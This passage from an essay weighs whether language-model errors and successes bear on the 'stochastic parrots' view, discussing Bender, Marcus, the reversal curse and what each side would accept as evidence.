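The post describes the Markovian version as dead, and the tracing studies support that. But its claim that language models are "not Markovian" is too strong. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state, and an ordinary language model fits that definition if the state is all the text it can read at once. The model can't be a frequency table, however. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of rows in a table covering every possible input would have more than 9,600 digits. The model has to generalize instead.

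Errors matter most to the optimization-artifact version, which the post calls the most clearly falsifiable and describes as "very ill, or dying". It predicts that scores will collapse when the conditions change, and tests with reworded problems check this directly. The results are mixed. New names and numbers now hardly affect the strongest models' scores, but many of these models still missed the unstated catch in the car-wash question.

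The reversal curse makes the frozen-knowledge version a bit more plausible than the post suggests. Models use a new fact flexibly when it is in the prompt but much less flexibly after learning it through fine-tuning, so putting information in a prompt is not equivalent to learning it.

The list has no separate entry for the claim closest to Bender and Koller's argument, that words have to connect to something outside language. Errors could be evidence about this claim if lacking that connection caused particular failures, as the octopus story suggests, but the one clear prediction, about sums, was wrong.

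### If the view is a description

Some defenders of the phrase intend it as a description, not a prediction. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the metaphor accurately describes how language models work and that such systems can still be useful. The essay explains training as the model updating a "statistical word ledger" after each guess. It grants that millions of people find the output useful, and objects to the models mainly for their effects on education and society. Bender and Mitchell both criticized the essay, partly for how it characterized their paper's aims.

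If "stochastic parrot" only describes the mechanism, then errors can't confirm the view and successes can't refute it. A machine that combines forms by probability will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and the description doesn't specify how often. Every result is as probable under this view as under its rivals, so the likelihood ratio is always one. Someone who holds this view can't cite an invented court case as confirmation and then dismiss a correct proof as irrelevant.

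"Ledger" is an inaccurate description because training adjusts parameters that many words and facts share, rather than recording entries that can be looked up. The essay acknowledges that newer training methods have considerably improved models but maintains that the basic process is still language in and language out. That is true of most chatbots, but it is also true of two people writing letters, so it doesn't settle whether either participant understands anything.

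### Unreliable and without understanding

Errors do establish that a system is unreliable at a given task under given conditions, regardless of why the errors occur. A lawyer whose chatbot invents one citation in 15 has to check every citation, whether the cause is text prediction, a scoring rule or a gap in the training data.

A tool can be extremely reliable without understanding anything, as a pocket calculator is, and a tired doctor who understands a disease very well may still write down the wrong dose. A critic who wants to stop a hospital from using a chatbot therefore needs only an error rate and an estimate of the harm, not a theory of meaning. Showing that a model has some understanding would not make it safe to rely on.

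Bender often makes both points together. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text where none exists. She also said that a model doesn't always provide real or useful information, and doubted that links to sources would solve the problem, because the sources may be unreliable and a reader who doesn't click can't tell whether they match the answer. The studies of citations and miscited sources strongly support her warning about links, but they don't show whether there is a mind behind the text.

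### What each side would accept as evidence

Bender has largely ruled out test scores as evidence of intelligence. Bender and Inie recommend asking what a model is "good for", and who is using it to do what, instead of what it is "good at". On this approach, a test can show that a tool serves a purpose but not that it has a skill.

Bender and Inie also quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers naming a part of their program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding". His demand is fair, and it is less restrictive than Bender and Inie's own position because it leaves open that somebody could meet it. Researchers who study model internals try to meet it by finding an unlabeled component, working out what it does, and changing it to check whether they were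 right.

Marcus has made his view much easier to test. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he once put the probability that current approaches would fail to scale to human-level general intelligence at about 90%, because the models were so brittle. If a network without explicit symbols performed robustly on unfamiliar problems, that would count against him. Tools complicate this test, because if a model solves a problem by writing and running a program, Marcus can reasonably call it the kind of hybrid he has been recommending, while others will say that a text predictor wrote the program.

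Among opponents of the stochastic parrots view, philosophers and psychologists have been clearest about what would count as evidence. Millière and Rathkopf hold that further findings can overturn the evidence from both successes and failures, and they want researchers to combine behavioral experiments with studies of the mechanism. If a model turned out to rely on a table of memorized answers, their case for its competence in that area would fail. By Firestone's standard, a failure that persisted after researchers had removed every plausible obstacle would also defeat that case.

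Public debates tend to address a vaguer question. At the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The question was whether chatbots really understand or are just data and calculations that simulate "true understanding". A good enough simulation would pass any test that understanding would pass, so neither an error nor a proof can settle that question unless the two sides first agree on something a simulation could not do.
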